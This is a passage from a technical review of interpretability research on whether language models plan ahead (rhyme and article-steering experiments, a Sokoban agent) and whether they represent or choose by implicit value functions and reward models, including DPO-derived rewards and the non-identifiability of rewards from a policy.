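Maar and colleagues, by contrast, call implicit planning universal in models with 1B parameters or more. They tested 23 models with up to 32B parameters. To redirect a rhyme from "sick" to "pain", they averaged the activations at the end of lines rhyming with each word, subtracted one average from the other, and added the difference to the activations at a single token of a new poem. In all 23 models, doing this at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme of the second. In a separate task, a similar change at the end of a question shifted the model's choice between "a" and "an" before it had named its answer.

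The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Hanna and Ameisen measured how often a model chose the right article unaided, while Maar and colleagues measured whether adding a strong signal shifted its choices. A small model could have the connection from noun to article and still choose the wrong article unaided because its own signal is too weak, so both sets of results on articles could be correct.

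The disagreement about couplets is harder to resolve. Hanna and Ameisen could steer the larger Qwen-3 models to a new rhyme about 40% of the time. The steering also changed words in the middle of the line, but with the steering still on, the model was just as likely to produce the new rhyme after its original words as after the changed ones. They concluded that the models plan forward in couplets but rarely backward. Usually a model seemed to detect that the line was about to end and then copy the rhyme sound from the first line.

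Maar and colleagues tested backward planning by deleting the last word of a couplet's second line and asking the model to complete the line without seeing the first. All their models restored the original rhyme more often than chance, so the remaining words must have carried some information about the ending. This test is probably more sensitive than Hanna and Ameisen's, because their steering pushes the model towards the rhyme and may hide a small contribution from the words before it. But the poem's subject could produce the same result. If the first line ends in "night", the second may well mention darkness, which makes "light" a likely ending even if the model never used the rhyme to choose the earlier words.

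Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, set a stricter test. An early feature that promotes a later word passes only if suppressing it changes the next token, changes at least one token in between and removes the later word. Given the carrot line, Gemma-2-2B wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", but none of its features passed. Those that promoted "habit" had an effect only just before the model wrote that word, so the model seems to have improvised.

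The same model did plan in some programming tasks. In one, it had to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which has index 1 in Python. When the model was about to write a comma, a feature was already promoting the "1" that would come several tokens later. Suppressing this feature made the model close the bracket without writing the sorting rule. So whether a model plans can depend on the task.

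### A plan or only a cue

Another problem with using rhymes as a test is that an intervention can succeed without any planning. Suppose a model looks back at the first line only when it needs a rhyme. If an experimenter changes the activations at "sick" to resemble those at "pain", the model will look back, find "pain" and rhyme with it. The intervention has changed the cue, much as editing the prompt would. Maar and colleagues found that steering at the rhyme word worked in every model they tested, but steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

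Ma and Rui's patching experiments suggest the same conclusion. Patching every layer at the line break made Gemma-3-27B produce the new rhyme in 67% of completions, compared with at most 7% for the 13 other models. In Gemma-3-27B, patching the rhyme word stops working at around layer 30, just as patching the line break begins to work, and five attention heads carry most of the information from the rhyme word to the line break. The other models kept using the rhyme word itself while generating the second line. The experiment used only five pairs of prompts, but the gap between Gemma-3-27B and the other models is very large.

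Jacopin found a similar absence in smaller models, with 0.6B to 2.6B parameters. Injecting a word's feature at the line break had a strong but brief effect. In one set of experiments on Gemma 2 2B, the injected word became the *first* word of the next line in 703 of 720 samples, and the rhyme did not follow it. Jacopin then replaced all the activations at the line break with those from a poem that differed only in its rhyme word. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the intervention. Jacopin presents this as a limit on where the Claude result holds, not a refutation of it.

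But a cue can also serve some of the functions of a plan. In Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that attend to the end of the first line and influence words before the rhyme. In one couplet, steering changed the ending "every trick" to "sun and rain". Copying only those two heads' activations from the steered run reproduced 89% of the shift towards the new phrase. So the rhyme sound affects the words leading up to the rhyme, even if the model has not yet selected a final word. Whether this counts as planning depends on the definition. Maar and colleagues require only that the model represent some property of the later word, and the sound "-ain" qualifies. Hanna and Ameisen also allow a planned "concept", which could include a rhyme sound, but their second condition requires the earlier words to suit that concept.

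Even the line-break result in Gemma-3-27B could be a copied cue, since the attention heads that create it read the rhyme word and may pass on only its sound. The Claude experiment is stronger evidence on this point, because "rabbit" and "habit" both rhyme with "grab it", so the rhyme sound alone cannot explain why suppressing one led to the other. The "an accountant" example also avoids this problem, because the prompt does not contain the noun or anything that sounds like it.

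Size alone does not explain which models plan. Llama-3.1-70B, the largest model that Ma and Rui tested, showed almost no effect at the line break. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that training may matter. A model that learns from existing text always receives the correct "an" before it predicts "accountant", even if it would have written "a". A model trained by reinforcement learning on its own output has to continue from its own mistakes, which may put more pressure on it to plan.

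Some newer evidence comes from a more capable model. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* describes a method that translates a model's activations into ordinary text. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet, the method indicated that the model planned to end the line with "rabbit" before writing that word. The translation identifies a specific future word, which a rhyme sound alone would not. But like a probe's output, it does not by itself show that the model uses that word to choose the ones before it.

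## Implicit value functions and implicit reward models

Leela's forgotten puzzles show that a network can represent a winning line and still play a different move. Explaining such choices requires knowing how the network ranks its options, and the usual tool for that in reinforcement learning is a value function. Researchers mean at least three things when they say that a network has a value function. A value function *describes* the network if an agent that compared those values would behave the same way. It is *readable* if a probe can recover the values from the network's activations. The network *chooses by* value if changing the values it computes changes its choice. Ngo's question, whether GPT-3 chooses actions *using* an implicit value function, is about choosing by value.

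### Every policy has a value function

It is far too easy for a value function to describe a network. In one branch of reinforcement learning, an agent gets credit for keeping its choices random as well as for collecting reward. The best policy for such an agent satisfies

log π(a|s) = (Q(s, a) − V(s)) / τ

Here π(a|s) is the probability of action a in situation s, and the temperature τ sets the weight given to randomness. V(s) equals τ log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/τ), summed over the available actions. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, use this identity to motivate searching for value inside language models, since it suggests a good policy may carry information about value.

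But the identity can also be used to construct values from a policy. Suppose an agent in the corridor steps right with probability 0.8 and left with probability 0.2 in every square, and set τ to 1. If Q(left) is 0, then Q(right) is log(0.8/0.2) = 1.386, and V is log(e^1.386 + e^0) = log 5 = 1.609. These values satisfy the identity, because 1.386 − 1.609 = −0.223, which is log 0.8. Adding 5 to all three values gives Q(right) = 6.386, Q(left) = 5 and V = 6.609, and the policy stays the same. It would also stay the same if the constant were different in every square.

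This agent may be following the rule "step right" with occasional slips. It has a Q-function only in the sense that one can be calculated from its behaviour. The same calculation works for any policy that gives every action some probability, including a language model's, so it can't show how the model picks its tokens.

### Reading value from a language model

Xu and colleagues treated a language model solving a problem as an agent that receives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The value of a partly written solution is the probability that the model will reach the correct answer if it continues. This value is a prediction that can turn out to be wrong, unlike the Q-values above.

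Xu and colleagues' probe was a small two-layer network that took the activations of one layer and output a value. They trained it by *temporal-difference learning*, which pushes the estimate at each token towards the estimate at the next one, and the final estimate towards the actual result. They then removed the inputs that the probe weighted least. The probe did about as well with under 1% of a layer's activations as with all of them. They call the remaining ones *value neurons*.

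The probe estimates value only roughly before the model starts to answer. Given one question that the model would get right and one that it would get wrong, the probe scored the first higher about 67% of the time, averaged over four models and two question sets. Guessing would give 50%, and question length alone gave 62%. For the smallest model, length was a better predictor than the probe. Much of the early signal may therefore reflect how hard a question looks. In a separate test at the end of completed answers, the figure was mostly above 80%.

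The value neurons do not seem to come from reinforcement learning. Xu and colleagues took the top 1% of neurons in a base model and compared them with the top 1% in two versions of it that others had trained further by rewarding correct answers. About 28% of the neurons in either set were in both, compared with 0.5% expected by chance.

They also trained a probe for the *temporal-difference error*, here the change in value from one paragraph of a solution to the next. They named the neurons associated with this error *dopamine neurons*, after the brain cells that signal unexpected rewards. One of these neurons peaked when the model found a key step and dipped when it made a mistake. The overall relationship was weaker than this example suggests. The correlation averaged 0.28 across the layers of one model, even after the researchers excluded paragraphs that changed the value by 0.3 or less.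 *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (Demircan, Saanum et al., 2025) reports a related finding in Llama 3 70B, which learns to solve small reinforcement-learning problems from its prompt.

### Whether language models choose by value

To test whether a model depends on its value neurons, Xu and colleagues set the top 1% to zero in one layer at a time. The model had 7 billion parameters and normally solved 75.2% of the problems in MATH500, a mathematics test. For comparison, they also zeroed the same number of random neurons, neurons that a similar probe used to predict the next token, and neurons picked by Wanda, a method for finding the important parts of a network. The table gives the resulting accuracy.

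| Layer | Value neurons | Random | Next-token | Wanda |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% | 76.4% | 74.8% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% | 76.8% | 48.2% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% | 77.4% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% | 75.2% | 73.4% |

Deleting the layer-2 value neurons also lowered scores on two other reasoning tests by 40.2 and 16.0 points, but changed scores on two factual recall tests by less than 4 points.

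The model evidently needs these neurons, but that doesn't mean it uses value estimates to choose its outputs. If it had lost only its estimate of how well a solution was going, it should still have solved the easier problems. An accuracy of 1.2% looks more like general damage to its reasoning. The factual-recall tests don't rule out such damage, because recalling a fact takes only a few words, while a single error can ruin a long solution.

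A model could also represent a value without using it to choose tokens. V scores the model's current situation. To choose a token by value, the model would have to compare scores for several possible tokens, and deleting neurons does not test for that comparison. It would be more informative to make one bad step look valuable and see whether the model takes it. Xu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary. They note that a probe trained on different answers might select different neurons, and that some of the selected neurons may simply have large activations.

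Another of their experiments suggests that models don't use all of this information. At each paragraph, a model wrote four candidate continuations and the dopamine probe picked one. Three models solved an average of 72.3% of MATH500 this way, compared with 66.1% when the continuation was picked at random, which is equivalent to the models' own sampling.

Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, studied this gap directly. They had language models cross a 5 × 5 grid while seeing only the neighbouring squares, and defined the value of a move by the length of the shortest route that would remain after it, given the obstacles found so far. A linear probe usually identified the best move even when the model made a worse one. Depending on the model, only the probe was right in 34.2% to 58.3% of states, and only the model was right in at most 1.8%. On a simulated shopping site,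 where the probe compared pairs of products to click on, only the probe was right in 39.8% to 43.9% of cases, and only the model was right in 8.3% to 12.7%.

The probe had an advantage because the researchers trained it on the correct values. It may also have computed those values from the model's map of the grid, which the researchers could also read very accurately. But it still ranked moves correctly when the agent had to take a detour and the straight-line distance to the goal was misleading. That ranking would be hard to compute from the map alone with a linear probe.

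If the models used these values to choose, pushing their activations along the probe's direction should reliably change their choices. Luo and colleagues found that this had limited and inconsistent effects. Directions learned from how activations change when values differ, for example when the same square is blocked or free, worked better. By using the probe to decide which way to push, they raised a 32-billion-parameter model's average shopping score from 0.358 to 0.452. However, blocking a square changes the model's representation of walls as well as value, so the successful interventions may not have worked by changing the represented value.

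There is better evidence that models can choose by something *like* value. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) built a vector by averaging a model's activations over passages describing good states, such as contentment, and subtracting the average for bad ones, such as dread. The model then wrote short passages about two meaningless "zones". Berg and Kaiser added the vector while the model reprocessed its passages about one zone, then stopped adding it and asked the model to choose a zone. The text was identical in every condition, and only the stored activations differed. The more positive the vector, the more the model favoured the zone whose passages had been paired with it. The effect was robust in five of seven models.

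In the one model family whose training they traced, the effect was nearly absent in the base model and emerged mainly during direct preference optimization, a training method described below. But the experimenters supplied the signal, so the result shows only that a model's choices respond to such a signal. It does not show whether the model normally computes one for its options or whether it predicts any future reward.

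### Value in the Sokoban agent

The Sokoban agent is easier to study in this respect because its reward is known and its critic outputs an explicit value. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) trained probes to recover the critic's output from the network's activations. Probes given activations for the whole board explained 97.7% to 99.7% of the variation, depending on the layer, while probes given one square at a time explained 41.0% to 79.2%. The researchers checked by eye and found no sign that the single-square probes were reading the values of different plans.

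A probe could still explain 95.2% to 99.5% of the variance in the value after the activations were averaged over the whole board, which removes all information about location. Taufeeque and colleagues think the probes were probably counting the squares the agent would step on, since that number almost determines the value. If the critic does the same, the network forms a plan first and derives the value from it, so it can hardly be using this value to select the plan.

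In the path-channel study, Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that the plan's path activations resemble a Q-function, which would score each direction in which the agent could push a box from each square. Targets produce positive activation and obstacles produce negative activation. Both spread along the routes, and the network usually selects the route with the stronger activation. These activations also drive behaviour, since editing the channels for box and agent movements made the agent take an alternative action in 88.1% of cases.

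The resemblance is incomplete, as they acknowledge. The training reward penalizes each step, so a Q-function for it would give longer routes lower scores, but the path activations ignore a route's length. The connections through which routes compete are also uneven, so "down" beats "right" in a tie. Taufeeque and colleagues call the mismatch with the training reward benign, which seems fair for ordinary levels. But any set of preferences over moves is a Q-function for *some* reward. To count as estimates of future reward, the activations should change when the expected reward changes, and they don't change when extra steps lower it.

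Taufeeque and colleagues nevertheless conclude that agentic mesa-optimizers exist, and offer this network as an example. Under Hubinger and colleagues' definition, such a system must search for options that score high on an objective represented inside it. The network searches, if crude evaluations count. Its objective is harder to find, but the best candidate is something like "connect each box to a target without hitting an obstacle", which is spread across the weights that start paths at targets and suppress them at walls. The same activations serve as both the plan and its score.

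Whether the network's objective is separable from its search matters because Hubinger and colleagues wanted an objective that someone could read to predict what the agent would do in a new setting. A good test would be to edit only the channels that mark targets. If the network then built sensible routes to a different square, its objective would be separable from its search. Without such evidence, the network is better described as a planner whose goal is built into its search, and it is premature to claim that it is a mesa-optimizer.

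### Rewards implied by a policy

Implicit reward models usually come up in connection with direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. DPO trains a language model on pairs of answers, one of which a person or another model preferred. Earlier methods first trained an explicit reward model on such pairs. They then used reinforcement learning to increase the reward while keeping the policy close to a *reference model*, usually the model before this training. The best policy for that goal is

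π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here x is the prompt, y is an answer, β sets how strongly the policy must stay close to the reference model π_ref, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when we compare two answers to the same prompt. Preference data contain only such comparisons, so we can train the policy on them directly, without training a separate reward model. Suppose β is 1 and training has doubled the probability of answer A and halved that of answer B. Their implicit rewards are 0.693 and −0.693, plus the same constant. Under the usual model of preferences, the probability that a person prefers A is 1/(1 + e^−1.386) = 0.8.

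This reward is implicit in a weaker sense than a plan in a network's activations. Computing it takes both the trained model and the reference model, but the trained model normally runs alone. Nothing in the derivation requires the trained model to represent how far its probabilities have moved from the reference model's. The reward may also depend heavily on wording. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) derives how training on some answers changes the implicit reward of another answer, and the formula includes a term that compares the individual tokens of the training answers with those of the other answer.

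Xu and colleagues tried using a similar log-ratio, between a trained model and its base model, to choose among candidate paragraphs. On MATH500 it averaged 63.5%, slightly worse than random choice. On an easier test with one model, it scored 92.8%, slightly better than the 90.7% from random choice.

In 2024, Rafailov and others applied the same algebra to single tokens. If s is the text so far and s′ is the text after adding token a, then

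β log(π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)) = r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s)

On this reading, the model's *logits*, the scores it converts into token probabilities, form a Q-function. A token's log-ratio can be high because the token earns a reward or because it leads to a state with a higher value. Summing the log-ratios over a whole answer cancels the intermediate values and leaves the total reward minus the value of the prompt. The policy therefore determines how whole answers compare, but not which tokens earned the reward.

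Other researchers extract rewards from models trained only to predict text. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes a proof that such a model's logits are the optimal Q-function for a problem in *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward from an expert's behaviour. *LC-ERD* (2026) contains a version of the proof. Subtracting V(s′) from Q(s, a) then gives a reward called the *endogenous reward*. The proof assumes that the training text is the near-optimal behaviour of an expert, but real text comes from many people with different aims. The proof also does not address the model's internals, so the resulting reward only describes the policy.

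*Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026) discusses rewarding each token by the log-probability a model gives it, and identifies a bias towards trivial text when this reward is optimized. The easiest way to get a high reward is to always write the most probable token. In the corridor, the agent that went right 80% of the time would learn to go right every time. Adding a bonus for randomness restores the original 80%, but then the reward adds no information beyond the original policy.

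### Many rewards for one policy

Even if an agent does pursue a reward, we cannot identify that reward from its policy. For the 80/20 agent with τ = 1, we can choose any value V(s) for each square, set Q(s, a) to V(s) + log π(a|s), and subtract V(s′) from Q(s, a) to get a reward for which this policy is optimal. The table gives two examples, both with V = 0 after the exit.

| Step | Reward if V is 0 in every square | Reward if V is 7, 8 and 9 in A, B and C |
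| --- | --- | --- |
| Right from A or B | −0.22 | −1.22 |
| Right from C, through the exit | −0.22 | 8.78 |
| Left from A, into the wall | −1.61 | −1.61 |
| Left from B or C | −1.61 | −0.61 |

One reward penalizes steps to the left more heavily, while the other gives about 10 for leaving. Observers could not tell them apart by watching the agent in this corridor, however long they watched. Moving the exit to the left of A could reveal the difference, because an agent that knew of the move would turn round only if it was pursuing the exit reward. Observers can therefore rule out some rewards by changing the environment. Without such changes, they need to find the reward inside the network.

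There they also have to tell a represented reward from a represented value, which differ in timing. For the corridor agent that always goes right, the rewards on its three steps are −1, −1 and 9, while the values before those steps are 7, 8 and 9. A reward signal would stay low until the exit, but a value signal would be high from the start and drop to 0 once the agent had left. A value signal should also fall if the agent starts choosing left or right at random, while the reward for each step stays the same.

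By these criteria, Xu and colleagues' probe measures something closer to value than to reward before the model starts to answer, because no reward has arrived yet. At the end of an answer, value and reward are the same number. The probe's more accurate readings at that point could equally come from a representation of whether the answer is correct.

Similar doubts apply to a representation that seems to be involved when language models learn from reward. *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* describes models trained in a maze whose symbols had no prior good or bad associations. The researchers extracted one vector from rewarded trajectories and another from punished ones, which pointed in nearly opposite directions. In tasks unrelated to the maze, adding the punishment vector made models describe themselves negatively, backtrack excessively,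 refuse requests and express uncertainty. The vectors had these effects even in models never trained on the maze.

The researchers conclude that training recruited an existing estimate of how well the system is doing relative to its goals. The vector could represent a value of this kind, but because it was taken from rewarded trajectories, it could also represent a reward that has just arrived, or success in general. One could test this by measuring it several moves before the reward, and again after changing the route the model is about to take. Even if it proved to be a value, the vector would not amount to a reward model, because a reward model must specify which outcomes count as going well.
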